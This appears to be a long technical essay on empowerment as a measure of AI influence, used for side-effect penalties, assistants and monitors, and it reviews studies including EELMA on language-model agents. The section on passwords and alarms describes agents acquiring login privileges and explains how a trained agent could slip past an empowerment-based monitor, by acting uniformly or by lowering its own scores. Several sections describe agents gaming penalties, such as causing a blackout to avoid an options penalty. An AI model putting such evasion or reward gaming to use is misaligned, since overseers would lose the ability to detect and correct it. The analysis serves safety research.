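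In the early version of the paper, Turner and colleagues considered adding up the scores for all horizons, with less weight on later ones, and concluded that this would not help. It fails in the traveller's case because two places with equal scores at every horizon also have equal totals. In the later version, they accept that empowerment could be adjusted, perhaps by measuring the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to whole trajectories, meaning the sequence of states the agent passes through. That separates the two routes, since the free one allows four trajectories, or 2 bits, and the tied one allows two, or 1 bit. Turner and colleagues still prefer their own measure, POWER, which is based on how much reward an agent could attain.

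Counting trajectories corrects the measurement of control over time, but the measure still does not reflect how much the consequences matter. This is because relabelling the trajectories leaves it unchanged, just as relabelling single outcomes does.

In the two-room case, the repair makes the robot's choice worse. If any sequence of six actions is allowed, the robot in the control room can press the button at any of six steps or never, which gives seven trajectories, or 2.81 bits. In the lamp room it has seven choices at each step, and every sequence produces a different trajectory, which gives $7^6 = 117{,}649$ trajectories, or 16.8 bits. The gap between the rooms grows from 5 bits to 14, and the robot now moves to the control room at any $\beta$ above about 0.14.

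### Charging for lost options

If a penalty on having options pays the agent to destroy them, a designer might charge for losing options instead:

$$R'(s_t,a_t) = R(s_t,a_t) - \beta\,\max\big(0,\; E_n(b_t) - E_n(s_t)\big),$$

where $b_t$ is again the do-nothing baseline. Smashing the vase now costs the agent something. The designer has given up the original aim, however, because an agent that gains influence pays nothing under this formula and can collect every key in the building.

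The formula also doesn't reliably protect the vase, because the agent can still swap it for the sushi. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper with that example, introduces a test world in which a conveyor belt carries an object to the right. A person at the end of the belt eats the object if it is a dish of sushi, but a vase falls off and breaks.

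Suppose the sushi is on the belt, a vase stands safely to one side, and the agent can place any surviving object in any of ten positions. If the agent does nothing, the person eats the sushi and the vase survives, which leaves ten reachable states, or 3.32 bits of empowerment. If the agent swaps the two objects, the vase breaks and the sushi survives, which leaves the same number of states. Empowerment has not fallen, so the agent is not penalised for breaking the vase or for depriving the person of lunch.

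Krakovna and colleagues avoid this trade by checking each state separately and adding up only the losses. They see no obvious way to build an empowerment-based measure that meets all their requirements for a side-effects penalty. Those requirements include penalising irreversible effects more than reversible ones and adding a further penalty for each additional piece of damage.

An apparently simpler alternative is to reward the agent for high empowerment, with no baseline. Irreversible damage usually lowers empowerment, so the agent would have a reason to avoid breaking vases. It would also have a reason to stop other people from doing anything irreversible, because the formula includes the number of states the agent can reach but not who or what reduced that number. For example, the agent can no longer move the sushi once somebody has eaten it, so it does better to take the dish away first.

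Krakovna and colleagues tested whether other penalties cause this kind of interference. They gave their agents no reward for touching the sushi and kept a hidden safety score, which was 50 if the person got to eat and 0 otherwise. Agents penalised for departing from the starting state took the sushi off the belt. Agents penalised for departing from what would have happened without their actions left it alone, apart from a few accidental pushes.

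That result suggests including the second baseline in the empowerment measure, and Krakovna and colleagues describe a way to do so. The agent would maximise its empowerment only over states that were reachable from the baseline. Since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, the agent would gain nothing by saving it. In the swap example, the agent would be unable to reach any of the baseline's states, so the measure would register the loss of the vase. The method works in a deterministic world but does not easily extend to a random one, where an agent may be able to reach a state only some of the time.

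A different way to narrow the penalty is to apply it only to what the agent cannot undo. Leike and colleagues suggest minimising the irreversible or "destructive" component of empowerment. Their example of such a component is the mutual information between the agent's actions and the difference in information, or in "value", between the current state and a future one. In symbols, with $V$ for whichever quantity the designer chooses,

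$$I\big(A;\, V(S_{t+n}) - V(S_t)\big).$$

They offer this in a sentence, untested, and say that it needs more research to formalise.

One of their test worlds shows what they hoped to achieve. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. Pushing the box down is the shortest route but traps it in a corner permanently, while pushing it to the right takes a little longer but lets the agent push it back. If $V$ falls only when something becomes impossible to restore, an agent that pushes the box back and forth has no influence on $V$ and incurs no penalty. Harmless, reversible options like the six lamps would not be penalised either, which removes the reason for preferring the control room.

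Some irreversible effects are necessary. For example, Krakovna and colleagues note that making an omelette requires breaking eggs. A penalty can allow for this if it is smaller than the reward for the omelette and larger than the benefit of saving a few steps by walking through a vase. To meet both conditions, the designer needs a penalty that grows with the damage.

Mutual information doesn't measure how bad an outcome is, even when $V$ is a measure of value. Suppose one agent can choose whether $V$ stays the same or falls by 1, and another can choose whether it stays the same or falls by a million. Each can choose between two distinguishable results, so each scores one bit. The formula uses the values of $V$ only to tell the outcomes apart. A penalty on this score would therefore be the same for the option of breaking a vase as for the option of permanently destroying the power grid. It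 would also give the agent an incentive to break the vase at once, because after that nothing it does can change $V$ any further.

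## What measured empowerment tracks in language-model agents and assistants

The earlier examples with lamps and buttons were simple enough to score by hand. A language-model agent is a program that reads text, such as a web page, and types commands in reply. Its influence is much harder to score because nobody can list every page it might reach. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) introduce EELMA, a method for estimating this influence from records of an agent's behaviour. They propose it as a measure of general capability that needs no list of goals, and hypothesise that agents with more influence will, on average, do better at whatever tasks people set them.

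### Estimating influence from text

A record contains only what an agent did, so EELMA estimates effective empowerment rather than the maximum. Each action $a$ in state $s$ gets a score,

$$\mathcal{E}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s_*}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{P(s_*\mid s,a)}{P(s_*\mid s)}\right],$$

where $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later. The score is high if the action made what followed much more likely than it had been before the agent chose. Averaging over the actions and states in the record gives effective empowerment.

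The older way to estimate these probabilities is to count how often each state follows each action. Counting fails with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state in different words. EELMA converts each text into a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then trains neural networks to pick the real later observation out of a set of decoys from other runs, once using only the agent's current observation and once using the action as well. If the action makes the real future easier to recognise, it carried information about that future, and the difference between the two scores estimates how much.

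Song and colleagues tested EELMA in small grid worlds and in Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could calculate the true values. The rank correlation between estimates and true values was 0.80 to 0.94. As in the original 2005 experiments, an agent had more influence among boxes it could move than among boxes it could not. When the researchers paraphrased the grid descriptions, the typical error was 0.30 bits for counting and 0.05 for EELMA. Paraphrasing reduced EELMA's accuracy more in Tower of Hanoi, where its average estimate fell to about 0.03 bits although the true average was about 0.30.

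They then compared four models on four sites in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on realistic copies of common kinds of website. They measured performance by discounted reward, which gives less credit for a success the longer it takes. On three of the sites (a code-hosting service, a copy of Reddit and the administration panel of an online shop), the rank correlations between empowerment and reward were 0.83 to 0.94. These are strong correlations, but with only four models per site, adding a fifth could change them considerably.

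Pooling all sixteen combinations of model and site lowers the correlation to 0.39. With sixteen independent points, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about one time in seven. It is still higher than the correlations for the simpler measures Song and colleagues tried, such as the variety of pages visited, which reached 0.16. The drop suggests that a bit of empowerment corresponds to different amounts of reward on different sites. GPT-4o had 0.71 bits on the Reddit copy and 0.46 on the administration panel, but earned more reward on the panel.

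### Wandering and error messages

Empowerment had no clear relation to reward on the fourth site, the shop itself. The table compares the shop with the Reddit copy for the three OpenAI models.

| Site | Model | Tasks solved | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit copy | GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| Reddit copy | GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
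| Reddit copy | o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| Shop | GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 0.070 | 0.50 bits |
| Shop | GPT-4o | 12.8% | 0.066 | 0.69 bits |
| Shop | o3 | 15.0% | 0.059 | 0.55 bits |

In the shop, GPT-4o had the most empowerment and solved the fewest tasks. Song and colleagues suggest that the tasks there were hard because they required reasoning about prices, such as finding the price range of a Canon photo printer. An agent may reach every relevant page and still get the answer wrong. Even on the Reddit copy, whether empowerment agrees with success depends on how one measures success. The o3 model solved the most tasks there with the least empowerment, but it took more steps, so its discounted reward was lower than GPT-4o's.

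The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, performed poorly on the Reddit copy, but its measured empowerment was about as high as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. It left the test site for the outside internet in 43 of its 106 runs (about 40%), more than twice as often as any other model. It made 130 visits to the real Reddit, 41 to Reddit's help pages and 49 to blank pages. Its influence was real because its commands determined which pages opened, but none of this helped with the task.

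Song and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on a second benchmark, τ-bench, in which agents act as customer-service staff who look up and change records by calling software tools. On airline tasks, where the models succeeded 28 to 34% of the time, empowerment rose with size from 0.59 to 0.74 bits, and reward rose with it. On retail tasks, where they succeeded only 3 to 7% of the time, the smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented many invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages.

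*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the information between action and outcome as the variety of outcomes minus how unpredictable they remain once the action is known, which makes it easier to see how a worse model can outscore a better one. Suppose a small model picks at random among sixteen tools that do not exist, and each error message repeats the name of the tool, much as the scribe copied the typist's keystrokes. The messages have an entropy of 4 bits, and each is fully predictable from the call, so the model scores 4 bits. A better model that always makes the one call the customer needs scores zero at that step, because the outcome never varies.

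*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Its agent can set $m$ irrelevant switches freely but never sees the hidden variable that matters. The agent therefore has $m$ bits of empowerment over the switches and no information about the variable.

### Passwords and alarms

The best evidence for EELMA comes from a test of access. Song and colleagues altered the shop's administration site so that agents started logged out. To use the site, an agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them, and it got no reward for doing so. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in during 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o-mini never logged in.

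Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when agents typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when they typed invalid ones. EELMA only approximates mutual information, so its estimates can be negative even though the true value cannot. Most of the evidence concerns passwords, for which valid entries averaged 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112. The gap for usernames was not statistically significant, partly because the agents typed only 22 invalid ones. A correct username also gives no access without the correct password.

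Here the score in bits did track something people care about. It rose when the agent logged in and gained control of a part of the site it could not otherwise reach, although nobody had built a definition of a password into EELMA. Song and colleagues propose using such scores as a first screen for agents that acquire privileges, since a developer can't list every dangerous privilege in advance.

How well an alarm would work depends on how many ordinary actions score as high as a login, which the difference in averages doesn't show. GPT-4o averaged 0.46 bits across its actions on the unaltered site. If scores on the two versions are comparable, an alarm set at 0.27 bits would go off constantly.

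The formula has another consequence for alarms. Let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The overall chance of any future is at least $\pi(a\mid s)$ times its chance after $a$, so

$$\mathcal{E}(s,a) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

An action that the agent nearly always takes can therefore score close to zero. GPT-4o typed 244 valid passwords and 265 invalid ones, and at that ratio a valid entry could score up to about 1.06 bits. If an agent entered a valid password on 99% of its visits to the login form, each valid entry could score at most 0.015 bits, so an alarm based on this score would be least sensitive to the most competent intruders. A developer could compare the agent with a weaker one instead of with its own usual behavior, but that would be a different measure from the one Song and colleagues tested.

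An agent that presses the button cutting power to a million homes once in a million opportunities has almost no effective empowerment, because that measure is an average. The per-action score for the press is 19.9 bits, because the press leads to a future that was otherwise extremely unlikely. This score would make an excellent alarm if the estimator had enough examples to recognise a blackout. However, turning on a lamp once in a million opportunities would also score 19.9 bits, even though the consequences are much smaller.

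A person who receives both alerts can see that one concerns a lamp and the other a city. This is the main reason a signal can be useful for monitoring and still fail as a penalty. An alarm only has to direct attention to the right places often enough to be worth the reviewer's time, because the reviewer judges significance, which the score does not measure. No one reviews a penalty in this way, so the agent is penalized as much for the lamp as for the blackout.

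Training also changes the behaviour on which the correlation depends. Song and colleagues measured agents that nobody had trained to raise or lower their scores. An agent trained under a penalty would search for behaviour with a low score and a high reward, and so would tend to find cases in which its influence score does not reflect the consequences of its actions. It could make its behaviour more uniform, since always pressing the button draws as small a penalty as never pressing it. It could also become less capable. When the researchers stopped their agent from reasoning in writing before each move, its score in the grid world fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and its reward fell too. A monitor can also become a penalty if developers retrain an agent whenever the monitor flags it.

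An alarm of this kind would miss some influence even without such training. Song and colleagues note that empowerment does not capture an agent's indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide. An agent could also do harm through many steps that each change little. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) measures the influence of skills and uses the influence of single actions only as a baseline.

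### Assistants that preserve a person's options

Other researchers have tried to raise empowerment, but the empowerment of a person whom the machine is supposed to help. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, wanted an assistant that could be useful without guessing its user's goal. They gave it the reward

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,E_{\text{human}},$$

where $c$ sets how much the person's influence counts. In a grid world, blocks trapped a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal, and the assistant could move them. An assistant that inferred the goal from a short, correct list succeeded every time and was faster than one that maximised empowerment. But if the true goal was missing from the list and the person started in the centre of the grid, it succeeded only 55% of the time, because it sometimes put a block on the goal. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time,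 in 4.8 steps on average.

Calculating empowerment was too slow for experiments with real people, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute: they simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the end positions varied. This extends an earlier method that counted the different states reached, which makes no sense when positions are continuous. Unlike empowerment, the substitute depends on which outcomes are reached, because it measures the spread between positions.

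Du and colleagues tested the empowerment substitute in Lunar Lander, a video game that most people find very hard. Twenty people played with two software copilots that could override their commands but could not see the landing site. The players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also got a small bonus for the empowerment substitute. The second copilot slowed and steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer. But when the bonus was set too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft can go almost anywhere from the air but has no options left once it lands.

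Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often continue past the point where the programmer has a decision to make, and the programmer then has to fix the result. The researchers used a language model to judge how predictable each continuation was in existing programs, then trained the assistant to supply the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold.

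A programmer's next piece of text cannot carry more information about the finished program than the text's own entropy, just as the button cannot carry more than one bit. Writing text that anybody could have predicted therefore gives the programmer almost no empowerment, so the assistant may as well write it and leave the programmer the choices that are harder to predict.

Eighteen programmers compared this assistant with an untrained one limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would rather use the new one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained one, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. More people, 61%, found its suggestions relevant, but that difference was not statistically significant. In simulations with a language model in place of the programmer,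 one version of the assistant had more than twice the success rate of the strongest alternative.

All the tasks were competitive programming problems, where a wrong line fails a test and does no further harm. Predictability is a reasonable guide to importance in that setting, but it can be a poor guide elsewhere. The method would leave the name of a temporary variable to the programmer if the name was hard to predict, even if it made no difference to anyone. It would also offer to write a line that deletes a customer database if that line was entirely predictable from the code around it.

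### The person who is not being helped

Other people are usually present when an assistant helps its user. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, showed in simulation that an assistant that raises one person's empowerment can reduce another's influence and rewards. The expanded version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measures how often this happens in randomly generated rooms on a five-by-five grid. A user and a bystander each walk towards their own goals while the assistant moves boxes. The bystander counts as disempowered if the trained assistant leaves them with lower effective empowerment than an assistant that acts at random.

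The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained each kind with two different objectives.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses when it maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander loses when it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
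| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56% of layouts. An assistant that inferred the user's goal did worse in every row, although the difference was statistically significant only in the last two. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so freezing the bystander benefited the empowerment-maximising assistant less.

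The assistants caused these losses in several ways. One stayed on the bystander's goal. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and then stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box blocking the way out, because the user had no use for that corner.

The percentages show how often bystanders lost influence, not how much they lost or whether they needed it. They also depend on the room layout. In a separate set of 110 layouts where people had to collect a key before reaching a goal, the empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 106.

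In those 106 layouts, the researchers also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment. Bystanders gained influence in 52% of the layouts and saw no significant change in the rest, but users reached their goals less often. The researchers acknowledge that the right weights are also hard to choose. Equal weights treat all bits alike, whoever loses them. An assistant maximising such a sum could justify cutting off nine households that have one light switch each, which removes nine bits, to give its user a dimmer with 1,024 settings, which adds ten.

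### Is empowerment almost all we need?

In the 2022 forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argued that a safe AI could simply empower people and would not need a detailed model of human values. Like the case for power penalties, the argument starts from the idea that power is useful for nearly every long-term goal. If so, an AI that maximises a person's power will act almost the same way as one that knows what the person wants. Cannell added in the comments that the plan for maximum power approaches the plan for maximum value as the planner cares more about the distant future. Cannell also saw an advantage in leaving out specific values, because values change and an AI that fixed today's values in place could do lasting damage.

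Charlie Steiner and other commenters objected that people want power in order to use it. Spending money, taking a trip in a submarine or chaining oneself to a tree in protest all give up options, so an AI that only maximised options would have a reason to prevent them. One commenter cited the copilot of Du and colleagues, which kept its craft hovering, as a real case. Cannell replied that the game was too short to count, and that landing would keep the most options open if the craft had limited fuel and its pilot hoped to live for years afterwards.

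That reply works for the lander, but it makes the choice of horizon the problem. The same critic pointed out that an AI that looks only a short way ahead hovers, and one that looks very far ahead never lets anyone spend their savings. Cannell accepted that empowerment conflicts with short-term wants, which is why the title includes the word "almost", and proposed combining it with learned human values for the short term. Cannell and the critics then disagreed about how much those values have to cover. Cannell thought the parts of human values furthest from empowerment were the most likely to fade anyway, while the critics thought those parts determine whether a future is worth having.

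They also worried that the AI might change the person. It could spend Monday earning money for someone to use from Tuesday on, or making that person hungrier for power, and either might raise the person's future influence. Cannell answered that a highly capable AI would find it more effective to create the wealth itself. That may be true, but it is a prediction about which method works better, and the measure does not rank earning money above changing what the person wants.

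Another commenter imagined an AI that sits a person in front of a box, encrypts everything they do and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Each action would lead to a different future, so the person would have enormous influence but no way to choose a good outcome. People could learn to compensate for the reversed mouse, but good encryption would make that impossible. Encryption only changes which action leads to which outcome, so it doesn't change channel capacity. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig have since proved that capacity can even rise while a person's goals become unattainable.

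## Adding distances or weights to an information measure

The lamp switch and the button that cuts power to a million homes have the same channel matrix once the names of their outcomes are removed, so any measure that separates them needs an input besides the matrix. The most direct fix is to keep the information measure and add a weight for each outcome, a loss for each mistake or a distance between states. In the scores below, the blackout counts as a million homes and the lamp as one, which overstates the lamp's effect.

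### Weights on outcomes

Suppose you hear about a freak storm in a distant region, and also that a tree has fallen near your parking lot and damaged several cars. Both events were unlikely, so both reports carry many bits, but the second matters more to you. Kelbert, Stuhl and Suhov (2017), in *Weighted entropy*, use this example to explain why one might want a measure that depends on what the outcomes are. Belis and Guiasu had proposed one in 1968, which multiplies each term of Shannon's entropy by a weight:

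$$H_U = -\sum_k U_k\,p_k\log_2 p_k.$$

According to *On Weighted Generalized Entropy for Double Truncated Distribution* (2020), they reasoned that an event removes two uncertainties, about whether it would happen and about its usefulness or significance for some goal. The weight $U_k$ is a non-negative number proportional to the event's importance.

Empowerment can take weights in the same way. Kelbert and colleagues define a weighted form of relative entropy, the quantity behind mutual information. Applied to actions and outcomes, it gives

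$$I_U(A;S') = \sum_a p(a)\sum_{s'} U(s')\,W(s'\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{W(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}.$$

Let $U$ be how many more homes lose power than if the agent had done nothing. An agent that presses the button half the time then scores 500,000, and an agent that switches off the lamp half the time scores 0.5. The maximum score, which corresponds to capacity, comes from acting 37% of the time and is 530,738 for the button and 0.53 for the lamp.

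The weighted score does rank the button above the lamp, but the bits have little to do with it. Theil (1980), in *Disutility as a Probability*, showed that ordinary information theory can express the weighted measure if one reads the weights as probabilities. To see how, let $\bar U$ be the average weight and let $v_k = p_kU_k/\bar U$ be each outcome's share of it. Then

$$H_U = \bar U \times \sum_k v_k\log_2\frac{1}{p_k}.$$

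The first factor is the expected number of homes that lose power, and the second is an ordinary amount of information, in bits. When the agent presses half the time, the second factor is one bit for both the button and the lamp, so the whole difference between them comes from the expected harm.

When the second factor does vary, it can make the weighted score misleading. An operator with a separate switch for each of the million homes can do no more damage than one with the button. But if the operator sets the switches at random, half the homes go dark on average and the second factor is a million bits, so the weighted score is 500 billion, about a million times the button's.

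Weights also depend on how someone divides the world into outcomes. Aggarwal and Picard's *Functional Equations and Information Measures with Preference* describes a rule for merging two outcomes, in which the merged outcome's weight is the average of the two original weights, adjusted for how probable each outcome is. If a single lamp goes out 99 times for every blackout, the merged outcome "lights go out" has a weight of about 10,000.

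Using weighted empowerment as a penalty makes one earlier problem much worse. A robot that is penalized at every step for having options can end the penalty by pressing the button. The penalty it avoids is $\beta$ points per step with ordinary empowerment and $530{,}738\,\beta$ with weights. The designer gave the blackout a large weight to protect the city, but that weight gives the robot a much larger incentive to cause the blackout at once.

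### A loss for each mistake

Shannon's 1948 paper already connected bits with losses, in a final part that grew into rate-distortion theory. Its subject is how far one can compress a message if some errors are tolerable. Let $d(x,\hat x)$ be the loss from receiving $\hat x$ when the truth is $x$. The fewest bits that keep the average loss within a tolerance $D$ are

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat x\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat X)]\le D} I(X;\hat X).$$

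Suppose the agent presses the button half the time, and an electricity company needs to know whether it has. A wrong report cuts power to a million homes. If the company accepts an average loss of one home, it can tolerate only one wrong report in a million, which requires 0.99998 bits. It needs no report for the lamp, since guessing gives an average loss of half a home. The loss function therefore distinguishes the two devices. But one bit fully describes any press, so a button that darkened a billion homes would still need only 0.99999997 bits.

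Howard's value of information, from 1966, avoids this ceiling because its unit is whatever the decision maker cares about. As *Informational Substitutes* (2017) defines it, a signal's value comes from the expected utility of someone who sees the signal and then chooses the best action. Subtracting what that person could expect without the signal gives

$$V(Y) = \mathbb{E}_Y\Big[\max_d \mathbb{E}[u(d,X)\mid Y]\Big] - \max_d \mathbb{E}[u(d,X)],$$

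where $d$ is the decision and $u$ its utility. A perfect report on the button saves the electricity company 500,000 homes on average, and one on the lamp saves half a home. DeGroot had already generalised entropy and mutual information to arbitrary loss functions, according to the short history in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026).

Howard's measure also works for rare disasters. If the agent presses the button once in a million opportunities, a report on whether it has done so carries about 0.00002 bits. A report on a lamp that someone flips at random carries almost 50,000 times as much information. But the report on the button is worth one home on average, twice as much as the report on the lamp.

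In a few special cases, the value of a signal is proportional to the information it carries. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) proves that in a standard model of investment, a signal is worth exactly its mutual information with the payoffs, divided by the investor's aversion to risk. It also cites Kelly's 1956 result that, for a gambler who values money logarithmically, a tip raises the growth rate of wealth by exactly its mutual information with the outcome. If the odds are even and the tips are wrong one time in a hundred, like the digits on Shannon's noisy line, the gambler gains 0.919 bits per bet, so wealth typically grows by a factor of about 1.89 with each bet.

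That factor is the same for someone who starts with ten dollars and someone who starts with a million. The investor can likewise buy more shares if each one moves by only pennies. Bits measure value here because the person who receives the information can choose the size of the stake, which the households in a blackout cannot do.

Another problem is that Howard's formula measures the value of knowledge, while a power penalty needs a measure of how much influence matters. If the company cannot restore the power or prepare for losing it, a report on the button cannot improve any decision and so has zero value, even though this is when the agent's influence over the city is greatest.

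### A distance between states

The third kind of number is a distance. Mutual information can be written as the divergence between two distributions, namely the true joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent. The divergence in question, named after Kullback and Leibler, can be large even when the underlying samples hardly differ. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, replaced it with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if moving probability costs its amount times the distance it travels:

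$$I_{\mathcal W}(A;S') = \mathcal{W}\big(p(a,s'),\,p(a)\,p(s')\big).$$

Neural networks trained to summarise images by maximising mutual information often picked up one or two small differences between images and ignored the rest. Mutual information is also hard to estimate when it is large, because a reliable lower bound from $n$ samples cannot exceed roughly $\log n$. Confirming the operator's million bits in this way would take about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ samples.

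The button can be scored by defining the distance between two states as the number of homes whose power differs. The measure compares pairs of an action and an outcome, so the designer must also choose a distance between the actions. If pressing and not pressing are at least a million units apart, the button scores 500,000 and the lamp 0.5. If they are one unit apart, both devices score 0.5, because moving probability between the actions then covers a shorter distance than moving it between a lit city and a dark one.

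Ozair and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to supply the distance in advance. They used Euclidean distance in their experiments and describe the choice as a way to encode prior beliefs about the task.

Robotics supplied the best-known test of the idea. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, wanted to stop robots from learning slightly different poses as separate skills, a problem they traced to the lack of any distance in mutual information. Their method maximises a simplified Wasserstein measure, with temporal distance, the smallest number of steps from one state to another, as the metric. The robot learns a map $\phi$ on which a single step in the world moves it by at most one unit. Each skill is a direction $z$ on this map, and the robot's reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

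$$r = (\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top} z.$$

Changing pose takes only a few steps, so it earns little. Crossing a field takes many.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. METRA was the first to learn varied ways of moving a four-legged robot and a humanoid from camera images alone, without any task reward. The mutual-information methods left large parts of the environments unexplored. An earlier method that maximised Euclidean distance learned to move when it had direct access to the robot's coordinates, but it failed with images, where the distance between two sets of pixels is not necessarily meaningful. Without further training, METRA's skills also gave the best results on all five goal-reaching tasks in the comparison.

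Adding distance solved the roboticists' problem. A robot that has learned to run in sixteen directions loses nothing if two of its codes swap places, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this point about skill discovery in general, where relabelling is a harmless symmetry. The designer of a power penalty has a harder problem, because swapping a lit city with a dark one matters.

METRA's own distance does not distinguish the button from the lamp either. Each changes the world in one step, so with two opposite skills, $z=1$ and $z=-1$, each scores 0.5. If nobody can turn the power back on, the distance from the dark city to the lit one is infinite, but METRA's map is symmetric and in effect uses the shorter direction. Park and colleagues suggest an asymmetric distance for such environments. That would reflect the loss, but the distance from a smashed vase to a whole one is also infinite, so it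 would not distinguish the blackout from the broken vase.

Later work has kept the distance objective and tried to add more meaning to it. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) starts from the Wasserstein measure and adds the symmetries of the robot's world. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* notes that many distances would fit the same formula. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) uses people's judgments of which skills are relevant. The two families may also be less distinct than they first seemed. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues have since analysed METRA as a form of mutual-information skill learning.

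*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) went back to mutual information, despite its known weakness, because METRA's total reward depends only on where a motion starts and ends. A repetitive motion that returns to its starting point gets zero reward. An impact measure built this way would also give a week-long blackout a score of zero if everything returned to its original state afterward. A real blackout might cause lasting changes, such as the deaths of people who depended on ventilators.

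### Options that still serve a goal

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, add a task instead of a distance. Ordinary empowerment considers every way of choosing action sequences. Theirs considers only those that do well enough at the task on average:

$$\bar E_h(s) = \max_{p(a^h)} I(A^h;S_{t+h}\mid s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[Q(s,A^h)]\ge \bar Q_s.$$

Here $Q(s,a^h)$ is the expected total reward if the agent carries out the sequence $a^h$ and then acts optimally, and $\bar Q_s$ is a floor. The goal limits how often the agent may use sequences that do badly at the task, but it does not change how the formula counts outcomes. A parameter $\mu$ sets how strict this limit is. Setting $\mu=0$ gives ordinary empowerment, and a large $\mu$ leaves only the best sequences.

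Increasing this score would not necessarily take the agent to its goal, because the score counts adequate options and ignores how much better than adequate they are. Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore built a separate policy that adds the task's value, multiplied by $\mu$, to the information term. They tested it in grid worlds where the agent loses one point for each step until it reaches its goal. In a nine-by-nine world, agents that ignored the goal had 1.93 bits of two-step empowerment on average and earned 1.78 points less reward than the optimum. As $\mu$ rose, both the empowerment and the shortfall in reward fell towards zero.

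In another world, the shortest route to the goal ran through a narrow tunnel. At $\mu=0.03$ the agent stopped at the entrance, at 0.04 it stopped one cell inside, and at 0.17 it went through. Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret this as caution, since an agent outside the tunnel is better placed if its goal changes.

They tested that interpretation in a larger world, where an agent with $\mu=0.03$ took a longer, more open route around a tunnel. After five to eight steps, the goal jumped to a random location. Over 10,000 simulations, the cautious agent did no worse after the jump than one that had been following the shortest route, and perhaps slightly better. This is weak support for keeping options open, especially because the goal moved in every trial, so the comparison leaves out the extra steps the detour takes when the goal stays where it is.

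The agent also gives up reward to keep control when $\mu$ is low enough. In one example, it could reach one goal through cells that carried an extra penalty, or another through cells where it often slipped sideways. It accepted the penalty at $\mu=6.7$ and risked slipping at $\mu=10.2$. At both values, it delayed choosing between the goals for as long as it could.

In the button and lamp example, suppose the task deducts one point for each home that loses power, and the floor allows an average loss of one point. The agent may switch the lamp freely, so the lamp still counts as one bit. It may press the button at most once in a million times, so the button counts as only 0.00002 bits. The measure now distinguishes the harmful option from the harmless one, but a penalty based on it would be almost zero for access to the button and much larger for access to the lamp. The measure makes more sense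 as a reward, since an agent would then have little reason to keep options that its task rules out.

*A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) takes a simpler approach, adding a multiple of empowerment to the reward. Its simulated robots did better early in training and finished competitive with other methods. With either approach, the agent avoids a blackout only if the reward already penalizes it.

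### What the extra number has to contain

A third device shows what each repair can express. This one is a button that restores power to a million homes after a storm.

| Measure | Lamp | Button that cuts power | Button that restores power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Wasserstein measure, distance in steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wasserstein measure, distance in homes | 0.5 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
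| Weighted empowerment, weights for homes that lose power | 0.53 | 530,738 | 0 |

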